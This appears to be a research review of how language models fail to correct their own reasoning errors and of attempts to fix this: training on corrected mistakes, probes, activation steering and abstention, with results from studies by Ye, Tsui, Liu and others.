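Answer thrashing shows that a model can compute the right answer, write it down, and still produce a different one because of something it learned in training. This differs from the usual problem, seen in the pens example, where the model never writes a correction. Opus 4.6 corrected itself repeatedly, but the correction didn't last. In that transcript, the memorised answer came from the problem statement, so reconsidering the last few lines couldn't remove its influence.

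### Pretraining on corrected mistakes

If models fail to correct errors because their training data lacks examples of corrections, adding such examples should help. Ye and colleagues tested this with their artificial school problems. Before some steps in the solutions, they inserted the name of a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, followed by a special token meaning "go back". In the pens problem, the solution would contain "Pens left", then the token, then the calculation of "Pens bought".

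At each step of a training solution, a mistake was inserted with probability r, then another with the same probability, and so on, for an average of r/(1 − r) mistakes per step. The values of r ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.5, a solution contains about as many mistakes as correct steps. All these models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on more mistakes were trained on fewer problems.

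The table gives accuracy on the longest test problems, which took 23 or 32 operations to solve. The models had trained on problems with at most 15 or 21. All the fine-tuning rows use data with r = 0.2.

| Training data | 23 operations | 32 operations | Average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free solutions | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| Corrected mistakes, r = 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Corrected mistakes, r = 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
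| Error-free, then smallest light fine-tuning | 63.3% | 71.9% | 85.2% |
| Error-free, then largest light fine-tuning | 78.8% | 85.3% | 91.8% |
| Error-free, then full fine-tuning | 88.3% | 95.6% | 96.9% |

Models trained on mistakes went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average at r = 0.2, and two to four times at r = 0.5. Ye and colleagues use an example to explain why training on mistakes need not teach a model to make them. In the example, a step has two right choices and eight wrong ones. If half of the training examples contain a mistake there, each wrong choice appears about 6% of the time and each right one 25%, so a model that favours probable tokens still picks a right one. Excluding the wrong names from the loss, so that the model was never trained to produce them, made little difference to accuracy.

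The gain was much larger than the roughly two points from regenerating sentences a probe flagged. They conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting one and trying again at random.

Training on corrected mistakes could also have taught the model to make fewer of them. A wrong name followed by "go back" marks a quantity that wasn't ready yet, which error-free solutions never do explicitly. The model trained on error-free solutions failed on about 22% of the 23-operation problems, so fewer than 0.3 retries per problem could account for the gain, but that rate doesn't rule out better first choices.

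Another result makes this second route more plausible. Ye and colleagues also created fake mistakes by taking a quantity from later in the solution, without checking whether the model could already have computed it, so some of them were acceptable steps. At r = 0.2, training on these fake mistakes still raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems from 77.7% to 91.0%, probably by teaching the model not to skip ahead. At r = 0.5, it lowered accuracy to 61.1%, perhaps because the model was learning to abandon too many good steps.

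Light fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, mostly failed to teach models to correct their mistakes. Ye and colleagues gave it about as much training as pretraining, but the smallest version did worse than no fine-tuning, and the best version at r = 0.2 averaged only 92.9%. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, worked well but used as many additional tokens as the original pretraining. Pretraining on corrected mistakes for the same total number of tokens worked about as well. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend including corrected mistakes in pretraining and "strongly discourage" relying on fine-tuning to teach correction.

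### A much smaller intervention

Tsui seems to have found the opposite. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA for two epochs on 5,306 traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

| Errors | Right answer, error in model's turn | Right answer, error in user's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
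| School mathematics | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| Harder mathematics | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

The blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting users. If its accuracy on school mathematics with the error in the user's turn had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. But most of the change comes from the model correcting more of its own errors, up from almost none to about a third on that set.

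The model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from the traces. Tsui excluded traces longer than 1,024 tokens, which removed most of the mathematical ones and left over 98% non-mathematical. The reduction was much smaller in a control run without the error-correction content, and Tsui concludes that this content accounts for a large share of the effect. The solutions used in the control run still worked through wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which resembles making a mistake and correcting it.

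DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, trained on about 600,000 reasoning traces, had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than those of the ordinary Llama models Tsui compared them with. Training on more than a hundred times as many traces therefore shrank the blind spots only slightly more, although the 8B distilled model was right far more often on the harder problems.

The two studies most likely disagree because their models started with different abilities. The models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had seen only error-free solutions to artificial problems, so they had to learn from scratch how to go back and choose another step. Llama 3.1 had trained on a large body of human writing, which must contain some corrections, and on examples of answering users who are mistaken. It could already correct most of the school mathematics errors in a user's turn, so LoRA may have had to teach it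 only when to use that ability. The effect of "Wait" supports this, since a single word can't teach a model how to solve a problem.

The two studies also measured different things. Tsui tested recovery from inserted errors, many of which the model could fix by starting again. Ye and colleagues tested accuracy on the longest problems, where the models had to avoid or repair their own mistakes. The blind spot can shrink a lot while ordinary accuracy improves only a little, because models rarely correct their own errors in either turn. The 5,306 traces are therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning data affect whether a model attempts a correction, but not that a similar amount of data would remove many everyday errors.

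Pretraining Ye and colleagues' models on data with occasional corrections, say at r = 0.01, could help separate these explanations. If light fine-tuning then worked, the earlier failure would have come from the complete absence of corrections in pretraining rather than from a limit of LoRA.

### An old direction with a new effect

Internal evidence also suggests that reasoning training builds on something already in the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the base model Llama 3.1 8B with the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it to study backtracking, where a model drops its current line of reasoning and tries another.

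The researchers had the reasoning model write 300 traces and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same traces through the base model and recorded its hidden states at layer 10, from 13 to 8 tokens *before* each backtrack. This is usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Subtracting the average hidden state gave a steering direction:

v = average h shortly before backtracking − average h overall

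Adding v, a direction taken from the base model's hidden states, to the reasoning model's hidden states made the reasoning model write "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often. A direction taken from the reasoning model's own hidden states worked about as well, and its cosine similarity to v was 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected backtracking to a direction that the base model already had.

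When Ward and colleagues converted the layer-10 direction into token scores with the logit lens, it did not significantly boost words associated with backtracking, such as "Wait". Directions from later layers did boost those words but were less effective for steering. The layer-10 direction therefore probably represents something more abstract, which the reasoning model's later layers turn into backtracking.

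Together with the effect of "Wait" on ordinary chat models, this suggests that pretraining can supply both information that might trigger a correction and some ability to carry one out. Ordinary training may leave out the link between them, which makes the model write the first word of the correction. That would explain how a model could represent an error clearly, correct it when prompted, and still write "14 − 2" without that prompt.

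This is still a hypothesis, because Ward and colleagues didn't establish that the direction represents an error. It might represent uncertainty or the end of an unproductive line of thought. In their sample trace, the reasoning model writes "wait, another approach" where there is no mistake to correct. They also measured how often backtracking words appeared, not whether backtracking improved the answers. Adding random noise to the hidden states also produced some extra "Wait"s, though far fewer than adding the direction did.

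The study covers one pair of models. The direction was active in much of the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, so removing it, or failing to find it in another model, would not settle whether a link exists.

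## Using the internal signal to stop or repair errors

If a model doesn't act on its own error signal, a developer can try to act on it instead. A program can run a probe while the model writes. When the error score is high, the program can make the model redo a step, or it can choose a different trace. The program can also change the model's hidden states directly. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The gains have usually been small, though not always for the same reason.

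### Redoing a flagged step

Ye and colleagues ran a probe after each sentence of a model's solutions to artificial school math problems. If the probe indicated that the quantity in that sentence could not yet be computed, a program deleted the sentence and the model sampled another, with at most ten retries per solution. Accuracy on the hardest problems in one test set rose from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps up to 32 partial solutions and continues the most probable ones, hardly helped.

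A perfect detector, which used the true dependencies between quantities, improved accuracy much more with the same procedure. So the model could often write a better sentence, and the probe limited the improvement even though it was 99% accurate overall.

Regeneration stops as soon as a sentence passes the probe, so it tends to keep mistakes that the probe can't detect. Suppose that at a difficult point the model names a computable quantity in 30% of attempts and an uncomputable one in 70%. If the probe catches 60% of these mistakes, as it did for real first mistakes, then 30% of attempts are right and pass, 28% are wrong and pass, and 42% are regenerated. With enough retries, about 52% of the accepted sentences (30/58) are right. A solution with three such points would get all three right only about 14% of the time.

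Sun and colleagues had the model redo single additions in word problems when a detector flagged them as wrong. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and repeated the equation up to the equals sign, so the model had to write the result again. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the two best messages, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and kept all 22 correct results. With a more forceful message, it corrected only 16 and changed one correct result to a wrong one.

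About half of the 685 steps in the test were wrong, so even the best messages repaired only around 6% of all the errors. This is surprisingly low, given that probes could often decode the correct hundreds digit from the model's hidden states. The model may have copied the result of the wrong equation, which was still in the context. Deleting the equation first, as Ye and colleagues did with sentences, would test this.

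Goel and colleagues compared three ways of responding to a high probe score on their multi-step problems with injected errors. The table gives the results for 65 traces from Qwen2.5-3B.

| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four next steps and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 |

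The researchers favour sampling several next steps because it breaks few right answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rescued four wrong answers and broke no right ones, though it uses roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Regenerating the previous step had a larger net gain on Qwen, but it broke 16 right answers. The models in this study solved at most 31% of the problems even without an injected error, so if these 65 traces were typical, those 16 were most of the answers that had been right.

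Regenerating the previous step also cut the share of traces flagged by the probe from nearly all to 32–39%. Accuracy didn't improve to match, which Goel and colleagues take as evidence that the direction their probe reads isn't the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But injected errors had lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, or three to five answers out of 65, so a net gain of five is about the most that removing them could have achieved.

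Yuan and colleagues asked models to revise whole traces. Asking every time lowered accuracy by 3 points in both the 3B and the 7B model, much like the reviews that Huang and colleagues tested. When they asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong, as a perfect detector would allow, accuracy rose by just 1 point. The 3B model had got 40% of the problems wrong, so it repaired about one in forty of those answers.

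A better probe would have helped little here, but a better detector helped a great deal in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. The models and problems differ, but so does what happens to the mistake. Ye and colleagues deleted the wrong sentence, while a model asked to revise still has the failed attempt in its context.

### Choosing among several traces

A developer can avoid revision by sampling several complete traces and keeping the one with the lowest error score. The usual alternative is a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer and needs no access to hidden states.

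Yuan and colleagues tried this on mathematics. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried it on multiple-choice medical exam questions.

| Study and model | Traces | Single trace | Probe's choice | Majority vote | At least one trace right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 59% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
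| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |
| Liu, Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 65% | 71% | 73% | 94% |

In mathematics, the probe often failed to select a correct trace when one was available. This is expected given its low AUROC among attempts at the same problem, estimated earlier at about 0.65 for the 3B model.

Liu's probe did nearly as well as the majority vote with ten traces and slightly better with three (70.6% to 69.2%), though that lead could be due to chance. The training data probably explain much of the contrast with Yuan and colleagues' probe, which was trained on one trace for each of 100 problems. Liu used 12,000 traces, including correct traces for the same questions as the wrong ones, so a probe couldn't separate them by question difficulty alone.

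Random guessing could account for the 94% in the last column, because ten guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 94% of the time. The 88% and 91% in mathematics are better evidence that the models could solve the problems, because guessing rarely produces the right answer there.

### Removing an error direction

Choosing between traces leaves the model's computation alone. Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning itself by removing the direction that their probe used to predict errors. They scaled the probe's weight vector w to length 1, which gives ŵ, and changed the hidden states during generation:

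h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

The edit multiplies the component along the error direction by 1 − α, so an α of 1 removes it. In the 3B model, accuracy was 53% without the edit, 55% to 56% for α between 0.5 and 5, and 47% at α = 8. In the 7B model, accuracy rose from 60% without the edit to a high of 64% at α = 8. On a test of a few hundred problems, changes of a few points could easily be due to chance.

This formula can push hidden states towards error. Suppose a failing trace has a component of 2 along ŵ and a correct trace has one of −2. With α = 1, both become 0. With α = 8, they become −14 and 14, so the edit moves the correct trace far into the error side. Subtracting a fixed amount of ŵ from every state would have tested more clearly whether moving states towards "correct" improves reasoning.

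Liu tested fixed pushes much more thoroughly. The study focuses on *overthinking*, its term for cases where the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten sampled traces but gets it wrong in another long trace. Because the model can usually answer these questions, lack of ability is unlikely to explain why a push fails to correct an error. At the best layer, a probe distinguished overthinking traces from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy.

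Liu then steered Llama 3.1 8B with 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength on 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with a direction matched to the type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Nine set-ups on Qwen2.5-7B changed it by less than 1 point either way. The same code did change refusals when used with a refusal direction, so a faulty implementation is unlikely.

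The edits were strong enough to change the model's behaviour. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers and made the model favour one answer option. Steering along a direction common to all types of failure lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the overthinking direction corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Erasing ten random directions changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average.

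Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 short cases, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed action. A probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies identified only 45% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

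That subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while 45% is the detection rate of a model that raised false alarms on 16% of the harmless cases. A fair comparison would use the probe's detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. Basu and colleagues also note that their keyword search missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%.

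The probe had another advantage, because the source of a case helped predict whether it was hazardous. Doctors wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The doctors' cases included 132 of the 144 hazards, and the patient messages included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that detected only the source of a text would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

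Basu and colleagues tried four ways of making the model report the hazards it had missed. Steering along the difference between hidden states for detected and missed hazards worked best. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and lost 5, no better than steering in a random direction.

The result at high strength is encouraging, but the experiment had no random control at that setting and tested the direction on the same cases used to compute it. The counts also cover only real hazards. A model that flagged every kind of case more often would also correct many misses, but it would raise more false alarms on harmless cases.

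In another method, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Holding the top 20 at the level typical of detected hazards corrected no misses and lost no detections, and doing the same with random features also had no effect. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the result would be the same if the edit had never reached the model's computation, so it is weak evidence about the features.

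### Directions that change checking

Edits have worked better when researchers derived the direction from checking or confidence instead of from failure. Phan and colleagues built a *critique vector* from pairs of runs on 1,000 school mathematics questions. In one run of each pair, the model recovered silently from an inserted error in its trace. In the other, the trace and the answer were both right. They averaged the hidden states over the final answer and took the difference:

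v = average of (h after wrong reasoning − h after right reasoning)

When they converted v into token scores with the logit lens, words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly" ranked near the top. They then added v to the hidden states of models while the models looked for the first wrong step in solutions they had not written. On ProcessBench, this raised accuracy on flawed solutions by about 5 points, while subtracting v lowered it. These opposite effects are good evidence that the direction matters, because an arbitrary disturbance would tend to lower accuracy whether it was added or subtracted.

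The vector v also helped models recover from inserted errors. On school problems with such errors, adding v raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding v gave a further gain when the researchers also appended "Wait" to make the model continue. The main drawback was that steering sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions.

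On ordinary problems, where any errors are the model's own, the benefit was small. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding v raised accuracy in 7 of the 16 comparisons, made no difference in 7 and lowered it in 2, although Phan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. Several of the gains are on competitions with 30 problems, where one extra right answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

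The largest gain from steering on ordinary school problems is also hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.9%, but in an earlier experiment in the same paper, it had answered 96% of this benchmark's problems correctly without steering. Something about the later test must have lowered its score, and the steering vector may have partly offset that effect instead of improving the reasoning.

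In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model stop checking. They took three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each and marked every sentence where a model reached a possible final answer. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but did so about five to nine times before stopping.

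After each proposal, the researchers inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probabilities of the digits. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings. Adding this direction right after a proposal lowered the probability that the next token was a word such as "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points.

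Cheng and colleagues then steered the model continuously, starting at proposals in the middle of a trace. Steering toward more confidence shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average, and steering toward less confidence lengthened it by about 2,500. Accuracy barely changed. Making the model reconsider more often therefore didn't lead it to correct many more mistakes, perhaps because most of the extra checks confirmed the same answer.

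Too much confidence early in a reasoning trace can reduce accuracy. Gentle steering from the start shortened the text by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo 3 32B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered much of the lost accuracy but shortened the text less.

A related method reads the signal without steering and stops a trace once a probe predicts the answer with high confidence. Cheng and colleagues cite Boppana and colleagues as an example. Stopping early can remove unnecessary rechecking, but if the model has already reached a wrong answer, it will stop there sooner.

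### Is the signal only a readout?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it. If the comparison is right, no later computation depends on the signal, so changing it should not affect the model's output.

Their experiments don't establish this. Choosing among traces and asking for revisions don't change the hidden states, so they can't show what the signal causes. A model could use an error signal every time it wrote "Wait", even if the signal were too weak to pick the best of twelve traces. That leaves the removal experiment, which has the problem with large values of α, and activation patching, which Yuan and colleagues call their strongest test.

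For patching, they took problems that a model sometimes solved and recorded its hidden states in a correct trace. They then put those states into a new attempt, either replacing the existing states or blending the two:

h′ = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_correct

With an equal blend, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero, and its text became incoherent. Two attempts at a problem seldom have the same words in the same places. In the pens problem, one trace might begin "3 × 4 = 12" and another "Tom buys 3 packs of pens", so the fifth token might be a digit in one and the word "of" in the other. A hidden state carries information about the current word, the sentence and what should come next, and patching transfers all of that along with any information about errors.

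Full replacement did less damage than an equal blend and left the 3B model with 35% accuracy. This may be because an average of two unrelated states doesn't suit either text. If only information about correctness mattered, replacing all of it shouldn't do less damage than replacing half.

A simple control would be to patch states from one correct trace into another correct trace for the same problem. If the text still became incoherent, the damage would have nothing to do with errors. A better test would use traces that are identical up to one token, such as "3 × 4 = 12" and "3 × 4 = 14". Researchers could also transfer only the component along the error direction and leave everything else in place:

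h′ = h_wrong + ((h_correct − h_wrong) · ŵ)ŵ

Yuan and colleagues also tried a narrower edit on the same problems, subtracting only the error direction. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%, which they don't discuss. These percentages would fit a set of just 15 problems, in which case the edit added two correct answers. The 3B model didn't improve, so this isn't good evidence that the signal is causal, but the 7B model's gain doesn't fit the claim that every intervention failed.

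Negative results also need careful reading because an experiment that tries only one or two steering strengths could miss an effect. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features in DeepSeek-R1 that changed the model's behaviour at moderate strengths. Pushing some of them harder returned the model to its original behaviour before eventually making it incoherent.

Liu's erasure result is the best evidence here that later computation uses the overthinking direction. If it didn't, erasing that direction should have done no more harm than erasing a random one. The 3.6-point drop is only moderately strong evidence, since Liu compared it with just ten random directions. Even if the direction does affect later computation, the model may not use it to detect errors.

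### Signals that share directions with the task

Liu's explanation is that the failure signal overlaps with information the model needs to answer the question. Suppose a model is choosing a drug for a pregnant patient. A direction that separates wrong traces from right ones might also carry some of the information about the pregnancy. A probe could use that direction to predict failure, but removing it would also remove information the model needs to choose the drug.

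As evidence of overlap, Liu reports that, on average, 88% of the signal for each type of failure lies along a direction common to all of them. This common direction is the general difference between correct and incorrect traces, so the figure shows that different failures look alike in the hidden states, not that they share a direction with medical reasoning. The harm from erasing the overthinking direction is better evidence of overlap with medical reasoning.

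Liu accepts that another explanation fits equally well. The direction might be part of correct reasoning, and failures might occur when that part goes wrong. There would then be no separate error signal to disentangle, and an editor would have to repair the reasoning itself.

Liu got somewhat better results than fixed steering by training a small neural network to make the hidden states of failing traces resemble those of correct ones. The network corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. This suggests that an edit that depends on the current hidden state can avoid some of the damage fixed steering causes, but it is one modest success after many failed attempts.

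### Editing the wrong thing

Another possible explanation is that many edits targeted a prediction of failure when they should have targeted checking, which could be a quite different part of the computation. After "3 × 4 = 14", an error signal might help trigger a correction that begins with "Wait". If so, removing the signal would leave the 14 in the text and make the correction less likely. Strengthening the signal would be more promising once the model has made a mistake.

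Yuan and colleagues tried only to weaken the error component. A negative α in their formula would have amplified it, and they could then have checked whether the model wrote more corrections. The opposite test would be to remove the component just before "Wait" in traces where the model normally corrects itself. If those corrections disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the component.

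This explanation fits the broader pattern, in which the directions came from differences in behaviour or context instead of from a prediction that the trace would fail. Phan and colleagues derived their direction from recoveries, and it improved error detection. Cheng and colleagues derived theirs from stated confidence, and it changed how often models backtracked. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found and the conversational-role direction that Tsui steered also fit this pattern.

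Steering can still create an effect that the model doesn't normally rely on, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also found traces that ended in resignation, with the model settling on an answer because it had spent so long on the problem. Low confidence evidently doesn't always lead to more checking.

On present evidence, the choice of target probably explains more of the disagreement than the other two accounts. It explains why only some directions reliably change behaviour. Overlap with the task can explain why Liu's edits did harm, which a pure readout can't explain. The readout account may still hold for the direction Yuan and colleagues used, but their tests were too indirect to confirm it.

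Even a well-chosen direction can only prompt the model to check its reasoning. The model must still find the mistake and correct it, which would explain why the critique vector helped much more with inserted errors than with ordinary problems.

### Flagging and abstaining

Flagging an answer for review or withholding it requires only that the signal predict failure, whether or not the signal is causal. It also matters less whether the probe has detected a bad attempt or just a hard problem, since the answer is more likely to be wrong either way. The high AUROCs across problems are therefore more relevant to flagging than to repair.

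Liu tested this by having a program withhold the answers that a probe rated least likely to be correct. With 40% of the answers withheld, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. But these figures imply that about 59% of the withheld answers were also correct. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, though this was higher than all five uncertainty measures that Liu computed from a single answer, the best of which scored 0.569.

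Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.635, but the different prompt lowered the accuracy of its answers by 5.7 points. Checking agreement among ten samples scored 0.804 on the training questions. A probe is most attractive when ten samples would take too much compute and the developer can access the hidden states.

Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate safety monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. For triage, the probe could look for hazards directly, without predicting whether the model will miss them. It would first need to be tested on cases from a single source, because differences between sources could easily have helped it.

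A flag's value also depends on how common errors are. In the test by Sun and colleagues, about half of the steps were wrong, and 178 of the 200 flags were correct. If only one step in 20 were wrong, about 30% of the flags would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates, which a reviewer might still accept.

A probe can also become less accurate when the model's sampling settings change. Liu's probe had an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out traces sampled with fairly high randomness, but 0.610 on the test questions, where the model sampled much less randomly. Liu attributes most of the drop to the change in sampling and to a different mix of right and wrong answers. A developer would therefore need to test the probe and choose its flagging threshold on traces generated the way the model will run.
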